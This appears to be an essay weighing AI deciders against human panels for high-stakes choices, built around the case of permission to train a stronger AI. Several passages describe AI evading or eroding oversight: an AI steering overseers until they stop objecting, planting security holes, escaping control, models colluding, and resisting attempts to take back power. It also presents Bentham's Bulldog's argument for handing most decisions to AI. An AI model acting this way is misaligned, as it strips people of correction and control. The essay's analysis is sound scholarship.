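# AI or a Human Panel for High-Stakes Collective Decisions: Who Chooses the Decision-Makers, and What Makes Them Legitimate

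## What does it mean to hand a collective decision to an AI or to a human panel?

A collective decision binds every member of a group, including those who opposed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* applies the idea to families, voluntary organisations and firms as well as to states. A country cannot apply a tariff to one citizen and not to the neighbour, for example, so it needs a way to decide for everyone. Large groups usually hand such questions to a smaller body, such as a parliament, a court or a human panel, meaning a small body of people who decide or advise on behalf of a larger group. Now that AI systems can do much of the analysis and writing that these bodies do, a group could also hand the question to an AI, with or without human oversight.

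A collective decision is high-stakes when it affects many people, is hard to reverse and leaves real losers. Some losers are almost inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock that a unanimity rule would let anyone block a decision that left them worse off, but would require so much bargaining that people choosing a rule in advance would accept something closer to a majority. Under such a rule, people can lose the vote and still have to live with the result. People who suffer a small loss can hope to win next time, but there may be no next time after a large and permanent one, so those losers have good reason to ask what gave the decision-makers the right to decide.

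### A case: permission to train a stronger AI

Suppose a company wants to train an AI model much more powerful than any that exists, and it needs permission to start. A panel of nine people must decide whether to grant it. In a second version of the case, a single AI system decides instead.

The case is hypothetical, but it has the marks of a high-stakes decision. Faster medical research would help people far beyond the company's customers, and a cyberattack or a model that escaped control would hurt them. A refusal looks easy to revisit a month later, but permission is harder to take back because thieves can copy a finished model and its developers may already have used it to build the next one. Some people lose whichever way the nine decide, since permission makes people live with a risk they would have turned down, and refusal hurts the company and the patients who have to wait.

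In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued that AI is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain and that developers must slow down enough to handle the risks. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, but proposed a law that would limit the pace of development and require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators. Someone would have to make the decisions that such a law creates.

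### The roles an AI can have

An AI can advise on the training decision by supplying recommendations, reasons or warnings while people keep the final say. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes how research on such advice moved from individuals to groups, where status and social pressure also shape the result. The paper compares two ways of helping a minority in a group whose members have unequal power. In one, the AI writes its own counterarguments so that dissent seems more normal. In the other, a member who disagrees passes the objection through the system. A junior member of the nine who doubted the chair's view might want either kind of help. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes an assistant that works with each participant before the group meets, helping them learn about the topic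 and asking clarifying questions.

As a drafter, the AI writes text that people then edit and adopt. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which turns a group's written opinions into a statement that all its members might accept. A human facilitator could use it for first drafts. If no human mediator is available, it could run the exchange by itself, and the AI would then be a mediator.

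*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes one such exchange. Usually three to five people each write an opinion on a question. A language model drafts a consensus statement, the participants criticise it, and the model revises it. The model's developers had tuned it to write statements that win as much approval as possible, without favouring any view of its own. In a large British study of the Habermas Machine, summarised in *Habermolt* (2026), participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Approval does not show that a statement is accurate, since all nine members could like a statement on the training decision that is wrong about the danger.

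An AI representative argues or votes on behalf of a particular person or group, while an AI decider gives the binding answer. Governments already let algorithms make some decisions from start to finish (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2022, *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*). Amodei distinguishes an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, from an AI that governs society. He was replying to a news report that he thought had blurred the two (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The training decision counts as governing because it would bind people who never asked the AI for anything.

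### Decision handoff and trust handoff

In March 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, posted a draft, *Types of Handoff to AIs*, that distinguishes decision handoffs from trust handoffs. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions in practice, regardless of who holds formal power. In a trust handoff, people rely on AI systems that could harm them if the systems chose to.

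Kokotajlo's everyday example of a trust handoff is a programmer who lets Anthropic's coding tool write most of a program. The tool could plant security holes that the programmer would never notice, but the programmer expects it not to. The larger example, of a decision handoff, comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future. In it, a superintelligent American system follows a specification, the written document that describes how an AI model should behave, which requires it to obey an Oversight Committee. The committee is formally in charge, but it doesn't object when the system negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart and puts the treaty into effect. Its members have learned that objecting wastes time, because on every earlier occasion the system explained why they were wrong and they came to agree.

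An adviser can become the decider without any change to the rules. The test is whom an outsider should study to predict the decision. If a child king leaves the kingdom to a grand vizier, the king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. Similarly, if an AI analyses the safety evidence for the nine members and they have accepted its last thirty recommendations, an outsider should study the AI to predict their next decision. A commenter on Kokotajlo's draft suggested the name "epistemic handoff" for a subtler version, in which a president makes every decision personally but works from briefings written by an AI.

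At least in theory, people could give an AI the opportunity to do harm without handing it their decisions, or the reverse. An AI could run a company's data centres, where it could do plenty of harm, while people still made every important decision. The reverse would require controls so tight that an AI could make all the decisions and still be unable to seize power, which Kokotajlo finds hard to imagine. An AI that behaves well may still be unsuitable for making decisions. Kokotajlo compares it to a candidate for chief executive who would never lie to the board or resist dismissal, but whose attitude to risk differs from the board's. If an honest AI were more willing to take risks than the public, it would permit training that most people would have refused.

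Kokotajlo expects powerful actors to hand off trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and to hand off decisions too late, when human approval mostly slows things down. One commenter doubted that anyone could check this forecast, because "trust handoff" has no clear boundary. In the commenter's example, a company's employees could ruin it if they all decided to, but it would be odd to say the shareholders had handed off trust. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight exists, how good the checks are and how concentrated power is in a single AI. Kokotajlo's draft does treat both handoffs as matters of degree. The objection seems weaker against decision handoff, because one can at least count how often the people with formal power change what the AI proposes. That count could still mislead, since an AI may have learned to propose only what they will accept.

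### Who decides, who selects and who writes the mandate

Every design for the training decision must specify who decides, who selects the decision-maker, and who writes the mandate, which sets out the decision-maker's question, powers and limits. A president could appoint the panel's nine members, a parliament could elect them, or a lottery could draw them. If an AI is to decide, someone has to choose the model and someone has to write its instructions. An AI would therefore replace the nine panel members but not the person or body that selects the decision-maker.

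The mandate can largely determine the answer. Nine people asked whether the risk is acceptable might refuse permission, but they might grant it if asked to weigh the risk against faster medical progress. The outcome can also depend on whether five votes are enough and whether the company may go ahead if the members cannot agree.

In the closest real case, one company made all three choices, and nobody outside it had to agree. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a refusal that the nine could later reverse might make a developer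 lose its position.

Amodei does not want companies to keep this power to themselves. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He would let the government use a well-defined administrative process to block training that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. The proposal does not yet specify which officials would rule, who would appoint them, or who would define "unacceptable".

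After an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* who chooses the decision-makers, and pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A company can shape a panel without sitting on it by proposing the law that creates the panel.

### Legitimacy and correctness

Legitimacy is the right to make a binding decision, which is different from making the correct one. A properly appointed panel may hear the evidence carefully, permit the training and turn out to be wrong, but its mistake does not show that it lacked the right to decide. A panel that took bribes from the company would have no right to impose its decision, even if that decision were correct.

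Philosophers disagree about how legitimacy relates to justice and performance. *Political Legitimacy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) reports that John Rawls thought institutions could be legitimate but unjust, though never just but illegitimate. Philip Pettit thinks both are possible, because a state may impose a just order in an improper way. Joseph Raz ties legitimacy much more closely to performance. In his view, an authority is normally legitimate if people better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by working things out for themselves.

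An AI with better judgement than any panel might pass Raz's test. But unless the people concerned had agreed to it, it would fail John Locke's, under which nobody comes under another's political power without consent. Much of the argument over AI deciders is about whether better judgement can justify authority without consent. Amodei's public position is close to Locke's. He wrote, as Castro reported, that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination".

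Perceived legitimacy, by contrast, is how far people regard a decision-maker or a decision as rightful. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in this sense and traced it to tradition, a leader's charisma and trust in the law. Perceived legitimacy can differ from actual legitimacy. The public might trust the nine because it does not know that the company picked them all, or reject a fairly chosen panel because it dislikes the verdict. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes the legitimacy of an automated system from its even-handedness. People could reasonably object to an AI having the job even if it treated every developer alike.

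Legitimacy can also be divided by its source. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that solve their problems. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the process in between. It depends on whether the procedure is effective, open and inclusive, and whether those who run it are accountable. In the training decision, a public consultation would add to input legitimacy, published reasons and a ban on members with shares in the company would improve throughput legitimacy, and a sound verdict would count towards output legitimacy.

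Schmidt argues that more participation can make up for mediocre results, and good results for thin participation, but a good process rarely makes up for either. A corrupt, biased or incompetent process damages legitimacy however wide the participation or good the policy. If Schmidt is right, a strong record of correct answers would not protect an AI's legitimacy from a scandal over who wrote its instructions.

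### Three ways to represent people

The nine members would act for millions of others. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin set out the main ways of doing this in 1967, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises them. In descriptive representation, the panel resembles the population, for example in age, sex or education. Authorisation is the act by which people give someone the right to decide for them, such as an election or an appointment under a law. Accountability is the duty to answer for a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Pitkin also asked whether a representative in fact serves people's interests, which depends on conduct in office.

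Resemblance and accountability can conflict, as Pitkin noticed. Nine people drawn by lottery may closely resemble the country's population, but voters can't remove them at the next election. Voters can remove elected politicians, but those politicians may resemble hardly any of them.

An AI fits the scheme awkwardly. A model has no age or sex, so it can't resemble the public in those ways, though its answers might match the spread of public opinion. A parliament could authorise it by law. Accountability is harder. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes between giving an account of one's decisions, as the US Supreme Court does in its written opinions, and facing punishment for doing badly. An AI can give reasons at any length, but somebody would have to check that those reasons actually led to its decision. Punishment would have little effect on a model, so it would have to fall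 on the people who chose the model or wrote its mandate.

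## Should an AI ever decide for the people affected?

People who would let an AI make collective decisions usually argue that it would make better ones than people do. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, has written one of the fullest recent versions of this argument. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argued that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good reason to. The essay is mostly about the distant future, including the use of resources in outer space, but the same reasoning would apply to the training decision. As a list of premises, it looks roughly like this:

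1. Whoever would make a high-stakes decision best should make it.
2. An AI could be more virtuous than any human, because developers can shape its character on purpose, whereas evolution was indifferent to morality.
3. An AI could be much more competent at the difficult factual and moral questions that advanced technology will raise.
4. An AI could decide quickly enough to keep up with rapid technological change, and people may not be able to.
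5. People can check whether a particular AI has these qualities before they hand anything over.
6. So once an AI has passed the checks, it should make most high-stakes decisions.

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over big decisions to today's models, and sets six conditions for doing so. There must be strong evidence that the AI is aligned, meaning it has no hidden motives of its own. It must be good at philosophy, and intelligent enough for the decisions in question. Its preferences must be coherent, changing only for good reasons, but it must not lock in its current values. It must also have a record of good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company. Before the full handover, people would make the big decisions themselves for a period, in consultation with AI. Bentham's Bulldog would generally prefer Claude's decisions to most presidents' if Claude, Anthropic's model,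 were coherent enough for the job, but thinks it isn't.

Most of the essay is about what AIs could become. Much less of it covers the premise that the best decider should decide, although someone could accept everything else on the list and still reject the conclusion by rejecting that premise.

### Virtue, competence and speed

Developers who can shape an AI's character can also reshape it. On the website of Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, one reader objected that companies and states could use their control over AIs to take over every institution the AIs ran. Bentham's Bulldog replied that an AI controlled by a giant corporation presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so it wouldn't qualify. The reader answered that a company could make its AI virtuous to encourage people to hand over power, and then take control of the AI. The reader seems to be right, because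 we can't learn from testing a model what its owner will do to it afterwards. The conditions would need to cover who can alter the AI as well as what the AI is like.

Competence is easier to check for some parts of a decision than for others. In the training decision, the AI would have to estimate how likely the new model is to escape control, and it could build a track record on such forecasts. It would also have to judge how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research, and there are no known correct answers to check that judgement against. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI reasons about ethics better than the best humans, but philosophers disagree about many ethical questions. In a Forethought podcast about the essay, the author and the host, Fin Moorhouse, also discussed whether people could recognise an AI whose philosophy was beyond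 their own level.

If there are no moral facts to discover, the essay's fallback is for the AI to work out which moral theories people would hold after careful reflection, then decide as if each theory had seats in a parliament in proportion to its support. One reader, who had voted for Brexit and was tired of hearing wrong explanations of why, doubted that anyone has good enough data about people's values to do this. An AI could improve the data by interviewing people at far greater length than any panel could. But it would still have to predict what people would think after reflection they haven't done, and they could reasonably dispute the prediction.

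Speed matters most when delay is dangerous. An AI-run cyberattack could spread within minutes, too fast for anyone to convene nine people to discuss it. But a panel could take a month over the training decision, where much of the hurry comes from competition between developers. A foreign rival might not wait for the panel, but an AI that decided in a minute would save only that month, and the company would still need much longer to train the model. The need for speed is a better reason to give an AI narrow emergency powers, much as stock exchanges let software halt trading, than to give it decisions that people have time to make.

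### Neutrality between rivals

Suppose two companies in rival countries both need permission to train. Each would distrust a panel of the other country's citizens, and might suspect a mixed panel of trading favours. An AI has no citizenship, no shares in either company and no career to protect, so both might accept it as the judge. Bentham's Bulldog describes a deal of this kind, in which rivals who each think they are morally right agree to let an AI decide because each expects it to take their side.

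At least one of them would be wrong about that, and the deal might collapse after the first ruling. The rivals would also have to agree on which AI to use, and whoever built it could have influenced its answers. As a partial solution, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could refuse to act on a plan until the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all endorsed it, while human and AI investigators checked for collusion. A reader at Forethought pointed out that so few companies build leading models that a small conspiracy could manipulate all of them.

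Requiring the models to agree would make it harder for one company to tilt the result, but any disagreement about the training decision would favor the company already ahead, because nobody would get permission and it would keep its lead. The rivals would therefore have to negotiate what happens when the models disagree, as they would with a human panel.

### A better decision instead of a human one

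European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions that software makes alone. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, looked for a general justification for such a right and found none. He argued that accuracy can't justify it, because machine-learning systems often make fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do. He also rejected the value of taking part as a justification, because criminal defendants usually participate through a lawyer, so the law mainly protects their choice of someone to speak for them. He also doubted that an individual right would do much about the power that large organisations gain from these systems, since scattered individuals would struggle to use it together.

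Huq proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. He also wanted it to respect due process, privacy and equality, though he left the details for later work. In a review of the article, the law professor Cary Coglianese described the idea more broadly as a right to better decisions by humans or machines (The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*). The review quotes Huq's suggestion that a machine may even be better for people's dignity. An impersonal system would spare welfare applicants the humiliation they may feel when a hurried official judges them.

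Huq gives an example of how insisting on human decisions can lead to worse results. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to pressure from residents and went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a much lower rate.

However, Huq limited his argument to decisions that governments make in large numbers, such as those on bail and welfare, where there are plenty of past cases to learn from. He excluded decisions with an ethical element, which he thought machines would not be able to make in the foreseeable future. The training decision has few precedents and is largely about what risks are acceptable, so his argument does not cover it.

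A defender of AI decisions could reply that this limit was technical and that Huq wrote before today's language models, which can discuss ethics fluently. If AIs learn to handle ethical questions well, the case for the better decision could extend to those questions too. That would still leave an objection from some theorists, which Huq acknowledged in a footnote, that a state's moral legitimacy depends on people taking part in its legal processes. He found this unconvincing but said he couldn't fully answer it without a complete theory of the state's legitimacy, which he didn't offer.

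Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticised the assumption that replacing flawed human decision-makers with machines must be an improvement. They argued that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examined the reasons given for the European right to a human decision, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity, and concluded that the right has failed on all of them. He wants the law to find other ways to protect human agency, because he thinks putting a person somewhere in the process is no longer enough.

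### What happened to the judges

Courts are a useful comparison because judges, like the nine panel members, make binding decisions and often don't answer to voters. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, a chapter published by the Institute for Law & AI, compares human and artificial judges. It is optimistic about equal treatment and transparency but raises concerns about judicial independence.

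Its main evidence is a bail algorithm that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained on records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In simulations, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates and new arrests by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. When the researchers set it to match the crime rate under judges' decisions, it jailed 40.8% fewer African Americans and 44.6% fewer Hispanics.

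The chapter calls the ability to see such alternatives "transparency of options". A judge can explain a ruling, but the explanation may be a rationalisation, and it doesn't tell citizens the trade-offs of a stricter or more lenient policy. The algorithm can show them those trade-offs, even if nobody understands how it works inside. An AI could similarly help the nine panel members by estimating how much each level of caution would delay medical research and how much danger it would avoid. These estimates would be much less reliable than those for bail, because the AI would have no equivalent of the hundreds of thousands of earlier bail decisions to learn from. Seeing the options is only useful to people who can still choose among them, so this is a better argument for an AI adviser than for an AI decider.

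Replacing judges with AI could threaten the independence of the courts. The chapter predicts that courts without human judges would lose democratic legitimacy. Legislatures would then write increasingly specific rules for them, and the public would blame legislatures for any ruling it disliked. Eventually even parties that believed in independent courts might give in to the pressure. Minorities would lose the courts' protection against hostile majorities, even if every ruling were better reasoned. An AI that ruled on training could lose its independence in the same way, since a government that disliked its answers could rewrite its mandate.

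The chapter also discusses the legal scholar Jon Michaels's fear that, without judges to persuade, fewer people would study the law closely, and there might be nobody to notice when officials abused it. The chapter replies that public attention could move from sensational cases to the laws themselves, where it might do more good. That is possible, but people often learn that a law is bad from a case in which it hurt somebody.

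### Expertise and authority

The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing what should be done doesn't give someone the right to be in charge. He calls the leap from one to the other the expert/boss fallacy, and in a 2006 debate on the website Cato Unbound he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He uses the example of a doctor, who knows more about medicine than the patient but whose right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

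In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know more than others. But he thinks expertise can justify authority only if people with any reasonable point of view could accept that the experts are experts. Unreasonable objections don't count, so someone who wants their own race to rule can't block an arrangement that everyone else accepts. A reasonable objection can count even when it is mistaken. Estlund argues that even if the pope had a direct line to God, a state still wouldn't be permitted to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

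Many reasonable people could doubt an AI's judgement in the training decision. They might distrust the company that built it, or think it was too willing to risk other people's safety. If Estlund is right, the AI would lack authority over them even if it had reached the best answer.

Accuracy still matters. Estlund points out that if fairness were all that mattered, a country could replace elections with a coin flip, which treats everyone equally because no one has any influence over the result. People want a procedure that tends to get things right. His model is the jury, whose verdict normally binds the jailer even when it is wrong, but only because trials are reasonably good at telling the guilty from the innocent. On this view, the best procedure is the most accurate one among those that all reasonable people could accept. A more accurate procedure that some of them could not accept would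 not give anyone the right to rule.

In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He argued that majorities boss people around too, and suspected that the test of general acceptability came close to assuming from the start that democracy was right. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund conceded that majorities boss people around, but said that bosses can be legitimate. He claimed only that knowing best isn't enough to make someone a legitimate boss.

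The philosopher Jason Brennan tried to avoid the fallacy by reversing the argument. As Caplan explains in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan thinks uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. He only has to show that incompetence is a reason to deny people power, not that expertise is a reason to give it to them. Even if his argument works, it would disqualify some humans without qualifying an AI. If a panel member knows too little to decide about AI training, a better-informed person could take the seat. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, argues that Estlund leaves some forms of rule by experts open, but it also offers a different reason why greater expertise need not bring greater authority.

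By Estlund's own test, his objection to AI would be much weaker if an AI's record became so good and so easy to check that only unreasonable people doubted it. That might happen with forecasts of whether a model will escape control. It is harder to imagine with judgments about how much risk people should accept, because reasonable people disagree about that even when they agree on the facts.

### Decisions that people cannot follow

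Amazon has stored goods in some of its warehouses wherever there was free shelf space, so unrelated products could sit side by side. The system wasted less space, but workers needed an algorithm to plan their route to each item. They knew what the system was for and roughly how it worked, but they couldn't have run the warehouse without it.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher worries that public decisions could end up like those warehouses. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do, even if humans remain formally in charge. He argues that legitimate decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it. Because growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, he concludes that it threatens legitimacy even when it produces better results.

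Danaher argues that when a system has coercive power over people, they need to know more than roughly what it does. Someone whom a tax algorithm selects for investigation should be able to examine and challenge the factors behind the choice, although they don't need to understand every line of code. He says this is difficult in practice because companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, machine-learning systems produce rules that even their programmers can't always explain, and each new algorithm interacts with many others.

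Humans are opaque too, as Huq and the chapter on judges both point out. Nobody can inspect the brains of the nine panel members, and their published reasons may not be the real ones. This reply probably wouldn't trouble Danaher much, since he doesn't think opacity settles the matter. He wants to weigh opacity against benefits such as catching more tax evaders and perhaps treating minorities more fairly, and he rejects a general campaign to dismantle these systems.

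Danaher is less hopeful about keeping the benefits while restoring public understanding. If the law required humans to review the algorithms, most citizens would have to rely on the few experts who could understand them, so an elite of experts would replace the algorithm. Giving everyone an AI assistant to explain the other AIs might not help either. When Danaher was writing, teams of humans and computers played the best chess, but the strongest human players weren't necessarily the best team members, because they second-guessed the machine too often. People with AI assistants might also learn to defer to them.

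Today's AIs can explain themselves in ordinary language, unlike the systems in Danaher's examples, and a better AI might give explanations that outsiders could test. This would answer much of his complaint about understanding but do less for participation. Sorota writes in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". A company that received a hundred clear pages on why it couldn't train its model would understand the refusal, but it would still need somewhere to appeal.

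### Accountability and equal standing

Sorota describes how the Dutch government used automated systems, with little human involvement, to monitor welfare benefits. The scheme falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud and contributed to the resignation of the entire government in 2021, a form of accountability that is not possible for software.

This difference makes AI decisions harder to hold to account than those of human experts, even though both promise efficiency and evidence, according to *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further, arguing that an AI has only borrowed legitimacy. A court or ministry can reform itself after a scandal, but an AI system depends on people outside it to repair its legitimacy. If they fail, the damage can spread to the institution that deployed it, as happened in the Netherlands.

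Accountability deters misconduct, but it also gives people a remedy after a mistake. The families needed someone who could clear their names, pay compensation and change the rules. Someone who shares Bentham's Bulldog's hopes could say that a truly virtuous AI wouldn't need accountability, because accountability exists to make flawed people behave. Such an AI might not need deterring, and it might provide some of these remedies willingly, but if it refused, somebody else would need the power to overrule it. Voters can at least punish the ministers who chose an AI while it works for a government, but there may be no such ministers if it has permanently taken over the government's decisions.

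Sorota also considers whether citizens stand as equals, using the philosopher Hegel's idea, revived by Francis Fukuyama, that people want others to recognise them as free and equal. An official can take a citizen's complaint seriously or treat the citizen with contempt. Sorota thinks an AI can do neither, so the people it governs would get no recognition at all.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, start from the same ideals of freedom and equality and find strong reasons for automation. When officials have discretion, people depend on their goodwill, and a claimant may feel obliged to flatter them. Automation can remove that discretion, so nobody is at another person's mercy. In the training decision, nine people would no longer hold power over millions of their fellow citizens. However, people would not be equal if a few of them could quietly change the AI's instructions.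 Those few would have more power than the nine had, because fewer people would know they were using it.

### Is participation only a means to good decisions?

Bentham's Bulldog has several replies to the complaint that AI decisions would disenfranchise people. Countries already stop children from voting, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer should have a say in which treatments scientists develop. If disenfranchisement is wrong, an AI that reasons well about morality would conclude that it is and leave people more room to decide. Keeping humans in power could also disenfranchise far more beings, if conscious digital minds come to outnumber humans and have no rights. Bentham's Bulldog also finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because it leads to good decisions.

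If that is true, better decisions would justify an AI decider in principle. But participation does more than help a group find correct answers. *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a critical essay on the idea of government as an information system, points out that people form their preferences in the process of governing as well as expressing them. Someone who attends a hearing on the training decision may learn that the danger falls mostly on other people, and change their mind. The essay also lists preventing tyranny among democracy's aims. Even someone who cares only about results has to count these practical benefits. By that standard, an AI that made slightly better rulings but left people unable to resist a tyrant would not be worth adopting.

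If participation matters for its own sake, an AI decider takes something from people even when every decision is right. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this loss would be worth accepting, because AI decisions could benefit billions of digital minds for every human who lost a vote. This argument depends on those minds existing in enormous numbers and being able to feel, which is far from certain. The essay also proposes a compromise in which humans govern the solar system and AIs decide about the rest of the universe. That wouldn't help with the training decision, because the people at risk all live on Earth.

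One way to test the claim is to imagine that the panel and the AI are certain to give the same answer and have the same side effects. If participation were purely instrumental, the public would have no reason to care which of them decided, except perhaps the cost. Many people would probably still care, for the same reason that adults object when someone makes a good choice for them without asking. But Estlund's coin shows that people don't value equal influence alone. The mixed view Danaher prefers, in which legitimacy depends on both results and procedure, seems to fit these cases best. It implies that an AI would have to be considerably better than a panel to make up for people's loss of participation.

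The comparisons with children and medicine are less helpful than they look. Children eventually get the vote, but adults who lost their say to an AI might never get it back. Patients may not choose which cancer drugs scientists develop, but they can refuse to take them, whereas nobody could refuse to live in a world that contained the new AI model.

Bentham's Bulldog also compares handing power to AI with electing representatives, which also lets someone else decide. The comparison works only as long as voters can remove the AI. A representative who could never lose office would be more like an elected monarch, and the original vote would become a weaker justification each year as people too young to have voted grew up. American federal judges are a partial exception, since they serve for life without facing the voters. But Congress can remove them for misconduct and rewrite most of the laws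 they apply, and their service ends when they die. An AI might face none of these limits unless its mandate imposed them.

The Forethought podcast mentions a version that would be easier to defend, in which people elect AI representatives, perhaps including a "President Claude". If the AI had to stand for re-election against human candidates and gave up power when it lost, people who rejected AI rule would be in largely the same position as voters who lose any other election, and could try to win the next one.

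### Taking the decision back

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that handing over power might lock in the narrow values of whichever AI received it, but replies that human control carries the same danger, since people have kept harmful institutions going for centuries. Bentham's Bulldog sees no obvious reason why leaving power with humans, who might later pass it to AI, is less risky than giving it to AI, which might later pass it back.

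There does seem to be a reason for people to wait before handing power to an AI. They can still hand it over in a year, but if they do it now, they may need the AI's cooperation to get it back. Waiting has drawbacks, and some harms could become permanent in the meantime, but it usually leaves both choices available.

As a safeguard, the essay recommends that humans be able to reverse an early handover through a legal process, such as a constitutional convention. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy (2026)* suggests more routine ways to change the rules that govern AI, such as regular dates for amending them and a right to submit petitions that officials must answer. It argues that people accept power as rightful when the rules come from institutions they already recognise as speaking for them, and that good performance alone isn't enough.

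A legal right to take power back from an AI would be useless if nobody could enforce it. People would need control over the computers that ran the AI, and enough practice to do its job themselves. Sorota describes clerks who hardly ever overrule an algorithm, partly because they have forgotten how. A panel that had left training decisions to an AI for ten years might be in the same position.

Reversibility also conflicts with part of the argument for handing decisions to AI. Bentham's Bulldog expects the most valuable AI decisions to be the ones people resist, such as taking the suffering of wild animals seriously, and thinks a human veto would make a better AI's decisions worse. Those are the decisions that would most tempt people to take power back. The podcast therefore raises the question of whether humanity should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't follow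 the Sirens. But Odysseus chose to be tied and knew his crew would untie him once the danger had passed. A permanent handover would bind people who hadn't agreed to it, including those not yet born.

### Asking a better AI for permission

Suppose an AI has passed all six of Bentham's Bulldog's tests, and a company asks it for permission to train a more powerful model. The AI estimates the danger more accurately than the nine panel members could, has no wish to please the company, and explains its verdict clearly. That would answer the objections about incompetence and hidden motives, and much of the objection about opacity. The AI would also do better than a panel whose members were tired, badly informed or hoping for jobs in the industry.

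The people affected by an AI's decision could still ask who gave it the right to decide, who can change its instructions, where they can appeal, and how they can dismiss the AI. Improving the AI's judgement would not answer these questions, because the answers depend on laws and on what people have agreed to. A parliament could answer some of them. For example, it could decide how much risk the country would accept, authorise the AI to apply that limit for two years, and keep the power to end the arrangement early. The AI would still make a real decision, but on a question that elected people had already narrowed.

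Even under this arrangement, taking back the AI's power to decide wouldn't undo a decision it had already made. Parliament could dismiss the AI the day after it wrongly granted permission, but the company might already have started training, and thieves might copy the model a few months later. For permissions of this kind, the AI's mandate would have to let people step in before a ruling took effect. It could also give the AI more freedom to refuse on its own authority than to approve, since a refusal is usually easier to correct.

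## Do AI systems judge better than human panels?

The training decision requires a forecast of whether the new model will escape control and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. People can later check only the forecast. An AI or a panel could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

When answers can be checked, the better judge is roughly the one who makes fewer errors, though some errors do more harm than others. Wrongly refusing permission to train a model delays some medicines, while wrongly granting it may let a dangerous model escape, so a judge who makes slightly more errors could still be the safer choice. A good forecaster should also be well calibrated, which means that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. Some forecasts can't be checked, because if the panel refuses permission, nobody trains the model or finds out whether it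 would have escaped. An AI or a panel would therefore have to prove itself on smaller forecasts, such as whether a model will pass a particular security test.

Questions of values have no agreed set of correct answers, so researchers compare judges' decisions with substitutes, such as the law as written or the opinions of experts. A judge can do well by one substitute and badly by another. Researchers can at least test whether a judge is consistent. A judge that prefers whichever option comes first on the page is basing its choice on something other than values.

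### Federal judges and GPT

Courts offer the most direct comparison between people and AI. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, published in 2016. The appeal was based on a real case from the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It had four versions, in which the defendant was portrayed as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same point) or went against it.

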